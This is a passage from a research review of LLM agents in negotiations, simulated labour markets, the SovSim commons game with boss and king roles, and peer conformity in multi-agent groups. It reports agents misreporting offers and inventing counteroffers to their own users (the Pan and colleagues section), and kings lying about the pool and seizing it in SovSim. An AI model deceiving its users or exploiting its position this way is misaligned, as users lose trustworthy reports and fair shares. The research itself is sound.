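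Companies also have a reason to keep access unequal, since they can charge more for better planning, greater reliability or more agents. Sharp and colleagues expect broad access to basic agents but continued inequality in the most valuable uses. They acknowledge that researchers have barely begun to measure who has which agents. One remedy they discuss is universal basic agency, which would entitle everyone to an agent of sufficient quality, perhaps from a public provider. That would protect people from having no agent or a very bad one, but others could still buy better ones.

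People with equal access to the same model may still get unequal results. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that then negotiated as buyers and sellers. The outcomes varied at least as much as in negotiations between humans, and they depended heavily on who had written the instructions. Imas, Lee and Misra call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own aims "machine fluency".

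This seems to conflict with Project Deal, where asking the agent to be aggressive made no clear difference. Project Deal may have differed because Claude interviewed the participants and turned their answers into instructions, so they didn't need to write a good prompt themselves. If so, a good interview could be an easy way to reduce this kind of inequality.

### Does the better agent win at the other side's expense?

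Project Deal was a small pilot among colleagues who volunteered. Anthropic ran it and sells both models, so a finding that the more capable one gets better deals is convenient for the company. Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between participants caused the gap in results, but it doesn't show that strangers or companies would see the same gap.

Academic teams also found in simulated negotiations that stronger models tend to get better prices, so the general direction does not rest on Anthropic's evidence alone. The size of the gap is much less certain. Anthropic did not make its market especially competitive, and a company's agent might press an advantage harder than a colleague's agent did. More suspicious buyers might also walk away more often, which would limit a skilled seller's gains.

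Comparing Opus with Haiku also doesn't show whether the more capable model wins when the two models come from different companies. When Liang and Xu paired different companies' top models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 67% of the profit as a buyer and kept 48% as a seller, far more than Alibaba's flagship kept as a seller. So the premise holds in the sense that some agents bargain better than others, but someone who pays for a company's best model doesn't necessarily get the best negotiator.

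A skilled agent can also help the people it deals with. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with each player valuing the chips differently. When some players let an LLM trade for them, the players without its help gained 21.6% more surplus, because the LLM proposed trades that were good for both sides. Every player had access to the same model, so the study did not test what happens when a strong agent meets a weak one.

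Platforms could make an agent's skill matter less by fixing prices so that agents can't haggle, although a better agent might still find the bargains first. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses another remedy, which is to certify agents so that each deals only with others of similar ability. By Project Deal's estimates, this would remove most of the price gap, since two Haiku agents agree on nearly the same price as two Opus agents. But people with weak agents could then trade only with one another, so they might find fewer goods and buyers.

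Changing how agents communicate has less predictable effects. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer against a copy of itself rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, but results for two of Google's models shifted in the seller's favour. A platform that sets prices or decides who may trade with whom also gains power over everyone who uses it. *The Agentic Web* argues that platforms already have tremendous power over their users, and that agents could do much to reduce it. It treats as an open question whether inequality between agents is worse than the inequality people already face.

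### Can people tell, and switch?

Competition should drive out bad agents if users replace weak ones that cost them money, but this requires people to be able to judge how their agent did. An ordinary customer sees one deal and has nothing to compare it with, whereas participants in Project Deal saw the results of all four markets.

People who can compare agents may still not choose the one that performs best. The players in *Choose Your Agent* tried three kinds of help: an Advisor that suggested moves, a Coach that commented on the player's own proposals, and a Delegate that acted alone. More players preferred the Advisor (44%) than the Delegate (19%), although groups significantly increased their combined surplus only when they had the Delegate. Some players may have knowingly given up money for control. Either way, market share would be a poor guide to which agent gets the best deals.

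Staying involved in the negotiation might protect users better than shopping around. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of user involvement in 11,200 runs of seven bargaining games with eight models. In one version, each agent got a written description of its user's preferences and negotiated alone. In the other, one agent could consult its user privately and needed the user's consent to finalize a deal. Both agents in each run used the same model, and another LLM, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user.

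Agents with a user present earned 13.7% more on average. The gain depended on what the user contributed:

| The user's part in the negotiation | Change in payout |
|---|---|
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% |
| Talks to the agent before it starts, then leaves it to the agent | +7.0% |
| Replies only with neutral phrases | −0.3% |

Haiku 4.5 gained the most, 19.0%, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7%, which may be due to chance. This suggests that a person with a weak agent could make up some of the difference by paying attention. But the simulated user was itself a capable LLM, so part of Haiku's gain may have come from better advice than a real person could have given. The study also never paired a strong model with a weak one, so it doesn't show that an attentive Haiku user would do well against Opus.

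Users who are involved in the negotiation may still miss a bad result, because their own agents sometimes mislead them. Agents misled or wrongly pressured their users in 14.3% of games. For example, they misreported the other side's offers or claimed to have made counteroffers that they had never sent. In one game, an agent promised its user a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system". The rate was 50.0% for Haiku 4.5, 16.3% for Sonnet 5 and 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Another LLM judged these cases, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the differences between models are large. People with weaker agents may therefore get less reliable accounts from them, even though they have more need to check the agents' work.

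Pan and colleagues found almost no correlation between this behaviour and payouts. A user can get a false report alongside a good price, so checking the price alone would not reveal the problem. Regular tests by someone other than the user would be more dependable. Sharp and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, the performance gap between free and premium agents on standard tasks. People could then learn what they lose by using a cheaper agent without having to notice it themselves.

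People also differ in how much time they have to supervise their agents. In the game where two players split $100, the side with a user earned 25.9% more, and most of what one player gains, the other loses. Someone with more time could therefore get a better deal than someone with less, even if both use the same model.

### Do the advantages compound?

If a weaker agent costs someone $2.50 a deal, they lose $250 each year over 100 deals. That yearly loss grows only if the winners can use their gains to win by more the next year, for example by buying an even better agent.

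*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that the best agents may give their users a bigger advantage than skilled human negotiators do, because agents can deal with one another far more often. An agent could haggle over every purchase a person makes, instead of the few a year they might haggle over themselves.

An agent's advantage can grow through reputation, because good work brings better ratings and better ratings bring more work. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated this in an online market where agents bid for small jobs. Unlike a human freelancer, a program can run many copies of itself to take on many jobs at once. When agents in the simulation could take more jobs at the same time, more of the jobs went to the agents with the best reputations.

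This concentration was lower when the market had more types of job. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets an equal share and approaches 1 when one participant gets everything, fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64. It fell because agents had a separate reputation for each type and could find a niche. These figures come from simple programs that acted at random, so they show what the market's rules tend to produce rather than how LLM agents would respond.

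When Chiu and colleagues put eight LLMs into the market, none took it over. The most successful, GPT-OSS-120B, had a 15.0% share, and GPT-5 had 14.2%. GPT-OSS-120B is free to download, and it won mainly by bidding low. In a separate test, agents prompted to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan ahead gained 1.5 times the market share of agents on the same model with standard prompts. Others can copy this advantage by improving their prompts, so it is unlikely to last.

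*Diagon* (2026), another simulated labour market for agents, also gives some reason to doubt that leading agents always extend their lead. Its trading network became less concentrated over time, though this does not mean that wealth was more evenly spread. Agents with a good record of paying for work tended to end up richer.

In real markets, people can buy better agents with money, including money their current agents have won from others. Chiu and colleagues' market also left out this way for advantages to compound, which is the most worrying one. Its agents improved by giving up a round of bidding to train, whether they were rich or poor.

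## Power that comes from the rules rather than from skill

Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents are copies of the same model, but the marketplace shows Ben's agent the lowest price Ana would accept. Ben can get the sofa for $100 even though his agent is no better at negotiating. His agent has power by position, a power asymmetry that comes from the rules of the interaction rather than a difference in ability.

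The rules can give an agent power by letting it move last, when the others can no longer change their choices, or by letting it see what they chose before it decides. They may also let it take an unlimited amount or control what the others know.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) separates position from skill using a simulation called SovSim, in which all four agents in a group run on the same model but one gets a better position than the rest.

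The agents share a common-pool resource, like the fishing lake in the tests by Piatti and colleagues, where whatever one user takes is gone for the others. The ecologist Garrett Hardin predicted that users would ruin such resources, which he called the tragedy of the commons. *Appropriating the Commons* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2002) recounts how field studies reported by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom challenged this prediction by showing that communities can govern shared resources. But users are often unequal. *Coordination and Cooperation in Asymmetric Commons Dilemmas* gives the example of small irrigation systems, where farmers near the head of a canal can take water before it reaches anyone else.

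### The rules of SovSim

The game lasts up to 12 rounds, which the prompts call months.

1. The pool starts at $120. Each agent takes a multiple of $3, normally up to $30.
2. Each agent earns a third of what it took, plus a quarter of what everyone left in the pool:

   payoff = own extraction ÷ 3 + remaining pool ÷ 4

3. The remaining money doubles for the next month, up to a maximum of $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses and the game ends.

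A group can therefore take $60 a month from a full pool, or $15 each, without shrinking it. Borah ran four versions of the game:

- **Equal agents.** Four citizens choose at the same time.
- **Boss.** Three workers choose first. The boss sees what they took and then chooses, with the same $30 limit.
- **King.** Three peasants choose first. The king sees what they took and may then take everything that is left.
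- **King who may lie.** The king also announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose. The peasants see only this announcement, which may be false.

Suppose three peasants each take $15 from a full pool, leaving $75. The king's choice has these results:

| King takes | King earns | Each peasant earns | Pool next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $18.75 | $23.75 | $120 |
| $15 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $120 |
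| $30 | $21.25 | $16.25 | $90 |
| $75 | $25.00 | $5.00 | $0 |

Each extra dollar the king takes earns him 33 cents but reduces his share of the remaining pool by 25 cents, so he gains about 8 cents. Each peasant loses 25 cents.

Taking all $75 is the king's best move only if there is no next month. If he does it in the first month, he earns $25 and the game ends. If he takes $15 every month and the peasants do the same, he earns $240, or $245 if he waits until the last month to take everything. A selfish king who plans ahead would therefore protect the pool for 11 months.

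### How often the pool survived

Borah tested eleven models and ran each game five times per model. The table shows the percentage of runs that lasted all 12 months.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
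| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 95 | 65 | 27 | 13 |

Ten of the eleven models always sustained the pool when the agents were equals, but seven never did when one agent was king. Kings used their power differently depending on the model, as did the agents that held $100 in the donation game. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 3 had the same powers as king, but their groups had opposite results.

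A boss can gain from its position without destroying the pool. In GPT-5's groups, the boss took about $30 a month and the workers about $9 each, for a total of $57. At those amounts, the boss earns $25.75 a month and each worker $18.75, although all four have the same limit. Workers might take less because they expect the boss to take more. For example, an o3 agent in the worker's role expected the boss to take $30, so it reasoned that the three workers together should take no more than $30.

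Groups lasted much longer when extraction was limited. In the six models that Borah analysed most closely, they lasted an average of 8.2 months with a boss and 4.5 with a king. This is partly arithmetic, since a boss who can take only $30 cannot empty a full pool alone. Even so, a designer can prevent some collapses by capping extraction, without changing the model.

Letting the king lie did less additional damage to the pool. In the same six models, it shortened the game by another 0.7 months on average, which could easily be chance. But the king's average share of what the peasants left rose by about nine percentage points, and payoffs became less equal. Gemini 3.1 Flash, which was not among the six, was an exception. Its groups lasted all 12 months with an ordinary king but only three with one who could lie.

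The kings gave a false figure in 108 of 115 announcements, usually too low, which gives peasants a reason to take less. Their prompt stated that the announcement need not be true and that the peasants would rely on it. The high rate therefore shows that the models readily deceive when given permission, but it is weak evidence of how often they would lie without it.

### What the correlation means

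Across the eleven models, the pool tended to survive for fewer months when the leader took a larger share of what remained each month (a correlation of −0.86).

Much of this correlation follows from the game's rules. If a king takes everything in the first month, the extraction rate is 100% and the game, by definition, lasts one month. The correlation also doesn't show that the king started the overuse. In o4-mini's groups, the peasants took more than a sustainable share every month, so the pool was already in danger when their kings drew from it.

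Gemini 3.1 Flash had the reverse pattern with an ordinary king. Its peasants took more than their share every month, but its king did so in only one of the twelve months, and the pool survived. So a powerful agent can also use its position to compensate when the others take too much. Because it moves last and can see the total so far, it's the only agent that can be sure of keeping the group within the limit.

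### Holding back until the last month

GPT-4o's king usually took between $15 and $20 a month, then about $75 in month 12. In month 11 it explained that restraint kept the pool healthy, but in month 12 it wrote that there was "no need to consider sustainability or regeneration". In the o3 runs that survived, the king also waited until the end to take a large share.

A selfish king who plans ahead would act this way, so eleven months of restraint are not good evidence that the king cares about the peasants. GPT-4o's peasants gave similar reasons for taking more in the last month.

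Equal agents seem to have done the same. Groups of Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3.1 Flash citizens earned exactly $920 in every run. They would earn that total if each citizen took $15 a month for 11 months and $30 in the last, which empties the pool. This also fits Borah's finding that these citizens took more than a sustainable share in 8.3% of their choices, or one month in twelve. However, the paper separately counts no over-extraction by Llama citizens, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. A 100% survival rate can therefore include groups that emptied the pool in the final month.

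### The human bosses and kings

SovSim adapts an experiment that Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) describe in *Bosses and Kings*. They put students into anonymous groups of four and used the same payoff formula, the same $120 pool and the same powers for the boss and the king. Each group played only once. There were 9 groups of equals, 8 with a boss and 19 with a king.

Groups with a king earned significantly less than groups of equals or groups with a boss. Having a boss made no significant difference to earnings from the common pool, though a study with so few groups could easily have missed a moderate effect. The human results therefore agree with SovSim about kings but give less support to the finding that a boss is harmful.

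Borah also concludes that GPT-4o's king behaved most like the human kings, but this misreads the human results. Cox and colleagues report that kings took $18.16 on average, but that figure counts only the amount beyond $30. The human kings took about $48 of the roughly $70 that the peasants had left. GPT-4o's king took far less, $17.40 in the first month. Llama 3.3 70B's king, which took $60, was the closest to the human kings among the six models compared.

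Even the corrected comparison is unequal, because the human kings played for only one month. A purely selfish one would have taken everything, so the roughly $22 they left suggests some concern for the others. An LLM king in the first of 12 months has a selfish reason to leave much more.

The students' behaviour also depended on where the money came from. In another version, people started with their own money and could contribute it to a group fund, which the king could then take from. The possible payoffs were identical to those in the common-pool game, and the peasants were about equally cooperative in both, but kings took a net average of $0.63 from the fund, compared with $18.16 on the same scale from the common pool.

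Cox, Ostrom and colleagues (2012), in *Provision versus Appropriation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, argue that reciprocity can explain this gap, while fixed preferences about fairness cannot. A peasant who contributes her own money has done the king a favour, but one who takes $15 from a common pool has left him with less than he started with. SovSim has no version with private money, so it can't show whether LLM kings make the same distinction.

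In *Power Asymmetry in Repeated Play of Provision and Appropriation Games*, Cox, Sadiraj and Walker (2022) found that unequal power also reduced cooperation when people played repeatedly rather than just once, especially when they took from a shared resource.

### Does power corrupt agents?

One reading of SovSim is that power makes a model give less weight to others' interests. Two people labelled 360 of the agents' written explanations as either prosocial, meaning concerned with the group, or individualistic. They labelled 80% of GPT-5's explanations prosocial when it was the boss, 25% when it was the king and 0% when it was a king who could lie.

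But GPT-5's subordinates changed in the same direction. Their explanations were 90% prosocial as workers under a boss, 35% as peasants under a king and 31% as peasants under a king who could lie. The peasants had no more power than the workers, so gaining power cannot explain the change. These percentages come from about ten explanations per role in each game, and an agent's explanation may not reflect what caused its choice.

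Corruption is also a poor explanation for kings who ruined themselves. Mistral Large 3's kings took everything in the first month of every run, and each group earned $40 in total. Even if the king had received all $40, he would have earned much less than the roughly $225 that a Mistral citizen earned in a group of equals.

**Short-sighted planning** explains these early seizures better. In one run, GPT-4o-mini's peasants left $78. Its king calculated that taking $72 would earn $25.50 that month, and took it without considering later losses. Borah's prompts may encourage this, because they give a formula for "your payoff this month" and never tell the agents to maximise their total over the game. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) studied a different pair of games in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, and found that agents told to consider only the current round settled on the selfish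 one-round outcome. Agents given a longer horizon and advice on how to cooperate did much better.

The printed prompts also omit the rule that the pool collapses below $12. GPT-4o-mini's king left $6 and wrote that this was a reasonable amount for regeneration. Under the rules it had been given, the $6 would have doubled to $12 and the game would have continued. Not knowing the threshold doesn't excuse a king who left nothing, because doubling $0 still gives $0.

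These models are not always short-sighted, however. In a separate quiz, the six models that Borah tested chose the sustainable strategy over immediate extraction in at least 92% of questions. GPT-4o-mini citizens also sustained the pool for 12 months, even though taking $30 would have maximised a citizen's payoff in any one month. The king's position may bring out short-term thinking because the king chooses after everyone else and can calculate a definite answer, whereas a citizen has to think about what the others will do.

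Role labels are another possible cause, since many stories portray kings as greedy. Borah repeated the king game, calling the players "Agent D" and "Agent A" instead of "king" and "peasant". GPT-4o-mini still collapsed in all five runs and GPT-4o still survived in all five, so the labels evidently weren't necessary for either result. But these two models were at opposite extremes, where a small effect would be hard to see, and Borah didn't repeat the test with models in between, such as o3. The original prompt also told the king that he had a "sovereign right" to the remaining pool, which might encourage an agent to take it whatever the agent is called.

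Last-round reasoning explains GPT-4o's late seizure but not the kings who emptied the pool in the first month. Yao and colleagues also found that agents valued cooperation less as the final round approached. When they withheld the number of rounds, a possible remedy, the agents switched erratically between short-term and long-term play.

**Fear of the king** can lead the peasants to cause a collapse themselves. Several o3 peasants reasoned that the king would take whatever they left, so each should take the maximum of $30. If all three do this, only $30 remains, and the pool collapses unless the king takes $18 or less. The peasants are responding to what the king could do, so this can happen even if he would have been generous. Cooperation also declined as power became more unequal in the mathematical model in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, which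 does not assume that power changes anyone's character.

Short-sighted kings and fearful peasants therefore explain most of the early collapses, with no need to assume that the models' values changed. A researcher could test this by stating the collapse rule, telling every agent to maximise its total over 12 months, and checking whether the kings still seize the pool. If they did, the lack of planning instructions would be a much weaker explanation for the seizures.

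### How far the results apply

Five runs per game is a small sample, especially because Borah set the models to choose their most likely output each time. Several models produced identical scores in all five runs, which makes those runs closer to one observation than to five. When Borah added randomness to the choices of two models, GPT-4o-mini still always failed with a king, and GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 100% to 80% at the two highest randomness settings.

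The groups had only four agents and the games only 12 months. The agents couldn't talk or form alliances, and they could punish a greedy king only by taking more themselves, which harmed everyone. In a real organisation, people could remove an agent that emptied a shared budget in its first month.

Using one model for the whole group isolates the effect of position but doesn't show how position and skill combine. A capable peasant might persuade a short-sighted king to wait, or a capable king might take more from weak peasants without destroying the pool. Testing this in SovSim would require groups that mix stronger and weaker models, and a way for the agents to talk.

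## When it is a mistake for one agent to defer to others

An agent can dominate a group without special powers if the others accept whatever it tells them. Sometimes, though, they should accept what it says. If the budget agent in a team planning a family's holiday has last month's air fare and the flight agent has just checked the airline's site, the budget agent should use the flight agent's figure. Carichon and colleagues warn that groups over-rely on confident members, but testing that claim requires a standard for how much reliance is too much.

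### Deference, conformity, persuasion and over-reliance

An agent may switch to a peer's answer for quite different reasons.

- Deference, as noted earlier, means switching because another agent gave the answer. The budget agent defers if it takes the flight agent's fare on trust, even when every other agent has a different figure.
- Conformity means moving to the majority's answer because it is the majority's. Suppose three agents choose the same hotel without giving a reason, and a fourth joins them just so that the team can finish. It conforms even if it has no confidence in their choice.
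- Persuasion means changing an answer because of the reasons offered. If a peer points out that the hotel closes in August, an agent may drop it regardless of who sent the message and how many others still want it.
- Over-reliance means deferring more than the other agent's reliability and independence justify. The budget agent over-relies on the flight agent if it keeps trusting fares that the flight agent often misreads.

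An agent that over-relies on others always defers to them, but it can do so without facing a majority or hearing an argument. Deference, conformity and persuasion can each occur without the other two, and each can make the agent's answer better or worse.

### How much three peers should count for

Suppose an agent answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and three peers are each right 60% of the time. The agent answers yes to one question, the peers all answer no, and nobody offers an argument. Whether the agent should switch depends on how correlated the peers' errors are.

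If all four agents err independently, the calculation is as follows.

1. The chance that the peers are all right and the agent is wrong is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.0648.
2. The chance that the peers are all wrong and the agent is right is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.0448.
3. One of these must be the case, so the chance that the peers are right is 0.0648 ÷ (0.0648 + 0.0448), or 59%.

The agent should therefore defer, because three weaker sources that agree can outweigh one stronger source.

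If the peers are copies that always make the same errors, their three answers count as only one, which is right 60% of the time. The chance that the peers are right and the agent is wrong becomes 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the chance of the reverse becomes 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The peers are therefore right with a probability of 0.18 ÷ 0.46, or 39%, so the agent should keep its answer. Adding two more copies on the same side would not change this figure, whereas adding two more independent peers would raise the 59% for independent peers to 76%.

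A little copying among the peers is enough to change whether the agent should defer. If the peers all copy one answer on some questions and answer independently on the rest, the agent should defer only if they copy on fewer than one question in six. The agent can't tell from the messages whether the peers copied, because copied and independent answers look the same.

### Copies of one model make the same mistakes

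Agents built on the same model have the same training and gaps in knowledge. Their answers may still differ because models usually choose words with some randomness, but this doesn't make their errors independent. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) attributes the correlation between their answers to differences in how hard the questions are for the model. If a model gets a question wrong 80% of the time, the majority of three attempts will be wrong about 90% of the time.

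Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, convert the correlation between three agents' errors into a number of effective independent votes:

effective votes = 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × correlation)

With no correlation, the three agents count as three votes, and with a correlation of 1 they count as one. The researchers tested three small models, using three copies of each. The three copies counted as between 1.3 and 1.6 votes when they never saw one another's answers, and as 1.07 votes after three rounds of exchanging answers.

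The figures for copies that didn't communicate imply correlations of about 0.4 to 0.7, far above the 1/6 at which the agent in the example should stop deferring. The comparison is rough, because questions that are hard for the peers are probably hard for the agent too.

The same problem occurs in two-option decisions. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 accept-or-reject votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and common misconceptions. The estimated correlation of errors between repeated runs of the same model had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and a majority vote of three runs was hardly better than a single run. These correlations are for the judgement that the researchers' statistical model assumes underlies each vote, so they are not directly comparable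 with those of Batra and colleagues.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. Li and Hai found an average correlation of about 0.6 between open models from different families. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine LLM judges was worth about 2.2 independent votes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

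Using better models may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often.

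The calculation changes if the agent that disagrees is also a copy of the same model. If the model answers a question correctly in 80% of its attempts, a copy that disagrees with three others has probably made a random slip, and the three are right 94% of the time. If the model answers correctly in only 20% of its attempts, the three are right 6% of the time. Deference among copies therefore removes random slips but reinforces the model's usual errors.

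### Why agents change their answers

An agent may change its answer simply because someone asks it to think again, but some studies count any move to the peers' answer as conformity. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents change their answers just because they are asked to think again.

Five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. They disagreed on 1,048 of these, and the researchers had complete data for 1,040, which gives 5,200 first answers. Starting from each first answer, they ran three separate versions of the next step:

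1. The agent reconsiders without seeing any peer's answer.
2. The agent sees the other four agents' answers.
3. The agent sees their answers and their reasoning.

Comparing the three versions puts each first answer in one of five categories.

| What the agent did | First answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when it reconsidered alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Kept it alone, but took a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers | 960 | 18.5% |
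| Took a peer's answer only after seeing the reasoning too | 487 | 9.4% |
| Changed in some other way | 143 | 2.8% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

Hao and colleagues call the 960 cases strict conformity, and they make up 29.3% of the 3,277 answers that agents kept when they reconsidered alone. Without the comparison to reconsidering alone, a researcher would have seen 2,436 changes after the agents saw their peers' answers and might have attributed all of them to the peers' influence.

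The label is broader than conformity as defined earlier, because it includes moves to an answer that only one peer gave. The count could also be too high or too low. The researchers ran the no-peer version once per answer, so some of the 960 may be random changes that happened to match a peer. An agent that changed its answer in the no-peer version could not count as conforming, even if its peers would have been enough to move it.

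The shares also depend heavily on the model. When agents reconsidered alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Of the answers that did not change, about 22% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and about 39% for Qwen3-Plus met the definition of strict conformity.

A separate test gives clearer evidence that GPT-4o is influenced by how many peers give an answer. Hao and colleagues took 250 cases in which GPT-4o had started with a wrong answer and showed it the answers of four invented peers, without any reasoning. It ended up right in 14% of cases when one peer had the correct answer, 61% when two did and 89% when three did. This is consistent with the calculation for independent peers, even though it looks like conformity. It would be a mistake, however, to give copies the same weight as independent peers.

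### Whether the changes helped

Of the 960 answer changes that Hao and colleagues call strict conformity, 349 corrected an error, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Agents that changed their answers only after seeing their peers' reasoning did slightly worse, with 146 corrections and 166 new errors.

Of the agents that started wrong and kept their answer when alone, 49% could not have improved by deferring because no peer had the correct answer, and only 11% faced a majority that was right. When a correct answer was available, the agents showed some ability to tell it from wrong ones. After adjusting for how many peers shared the agent's first answer, agents shown only their peers' answers switched from wrong to right in 33% of cases and from right to wrong in 24%.

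So telling agents to be more independent isn't an obvious remedy. When the researchers tried this on the 20% of cases where they predicted a switch was most likely, both harmful and helpful switches fell, and accuracy did not measurably change.

A peer's reasons can also mislead an agent. In cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to sway, it adopted an invented peer's wrong answer 64% of the time when it saw only the answer, and 87% of the time when the answer came with a plausible but false explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus adopted the wrong answer less often, but the false explanation also raised their rates, from 20% to 37% and from 23% to 54% respectively.

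An agent can change its answer even when there is no peer to defer to. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, asked six small open models a question, then added six lines that all stated the same wrong answer. The models changed 66.5% of their correct answers when the lines named no speaker, and 57.4% when the lines were attributed to numbered people. Asking the models to double-check changed only 10.3%. Six unattributed lines stating the correct answer also fixed 63.1% of wrong answers.

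This fits none of the four definitions, because there was no other agent, majority or argument. Hu and Qu suggest that the models may treat each repetition as further evidence. If so, several copies passing a message around could give it more weight each time it appears, even though it contains nothing new.

### Persuaded, or only agreeing aloud

An agent that changes its answer usually writes an explanation, but the explanation may not describe what caused the change. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that had just read their peers' messages and made them answer before writing any reasoning. Of the Qwen3.5-9B agents that later changed their answer in the debate, 65% already gave the new answer at this point. Among agents that changed their answer without seeing peers' messages, 22% did.

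The peers' reasoning could still have persuaded the agents. When the researchers separated the peers' reasoning from their final answers, the reasoning alone moved Qwen3.5-9B about twice as much as the answer alone. But reasoning often reveals the answer, so this result doesn't measure persuasion alone.

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked inside the models instead. They used two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located?" To answer "Madrid", a model first has to work out the unstated premise that the country is Spain.

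In the main version of the experiment:

1. The agent answers alone. Only questions that it gets right go any further.
2. Three scripted peers all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, without reasons.
3. The agent answers again. Just before its first word, the researchers read its activations, the numbers that one layer of the model passes to the next.

They read the activations with the Jacobian lens, which uses them to rank the words the model is ready to produce. Their score is the rate at which the original premise appeared in the top 100 words, out of a vocabulary of more than 128,000, minus the rate for an unrelated place. A score of 0.85 means that the rate for the original premise, such as Spain, was 85 percentage points higher than for the unrelated place.

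They then repeated the experiment, replacing the agent's first answer with the words "answer submitted". The scores below cover only agents that gave in to the majority.

| Model | Gave in | Premise score | Gave in, first answer hidden | Premise score, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
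| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

Many agents that gave in still represented the premise of the answer they had abandoned. The signal remained in all four models when that answer was hidden, so the agents weren't just reading the premise back from it. Ni and Zou conclude that a group's stated consensus can overstate how much its members agree.

Hiding the first answer also changed how often the agents gave in. Qwen3.5-4B gave in 8% of the time when it could see its first answer and 89% when it could not, although the questions and the peers' messages were the same. Its apparent resistance depended mostly on seeing its own answer in the transcript, not on how well it knew the fact. A developer who trims old messages to save space could therefore make such an agent much easier to sway. Llama, however, gave in less often when its first answer was hidden. Ni and Zou had not planned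 this comparison in advance.

They also tested whether the original premise could still affect the answer. When they strengthened the activations associated with it, Qwen3.5-4B returned to its original answer in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they strengthened those associated with an unrelated place. For Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%. The intervention had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

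### What the readings cannot show

Social psychologists distinguish between outwardly going along with a group (public compliance) and actually agreeing with it (private acceptance). Ni and Zou argue that the Qwen agents look like they comply without accepting. The evidence fits that description, but it also fits sincere deference. Someone who accepts a doctor's diagnosis may still remember why they suspected something else. Similarly, a model could link the Sagrada Familia with Spain and still favour Rome because three peers chose it. The readings show that the premise is present, but they don't show which answer the model treats as more likely to be true.

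A low score is even harder to interpret. In another test, a coordinator ordered agents to give a particular answer whatever they believed, and they obeyed almost every time. Nobody had tried to persuade them, yet the original premise scored only 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and almost zero in the other three models. Llama's score of 0.03 is therefore not evidence that its agents sincerely changed their view.

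If the researchers count only the top ten words instead of the top 100, the score falls to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the others. The 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B comes from just 54 cases, because few of its agents gave in while they could see their first answer. Since the scripted peers gave no reasons, the main experiment can't show what happens inside an agent when a good argument changes its answer.

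The readings are not a reliable guide to the right answer either. Ni and Zou let copies of each model debate freely, then compared a vote based on stated answers with one based on the readings. After the first round of discussion, the vote based on stated answers was at least as accurate for all four models. For Qwen3.5-4B, it was right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for the vote based on the readings.

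## How one agent or a few come to dominate a group

In the team planning a family's holiday, the flight agent's choice might prevail because two other agents agree with it, because it writes three paragraphs while the others write one sentence, or because it is known to run on the best model. An experiment can vary these sources of influence one at a time.

### One agent deciding after hearing five others

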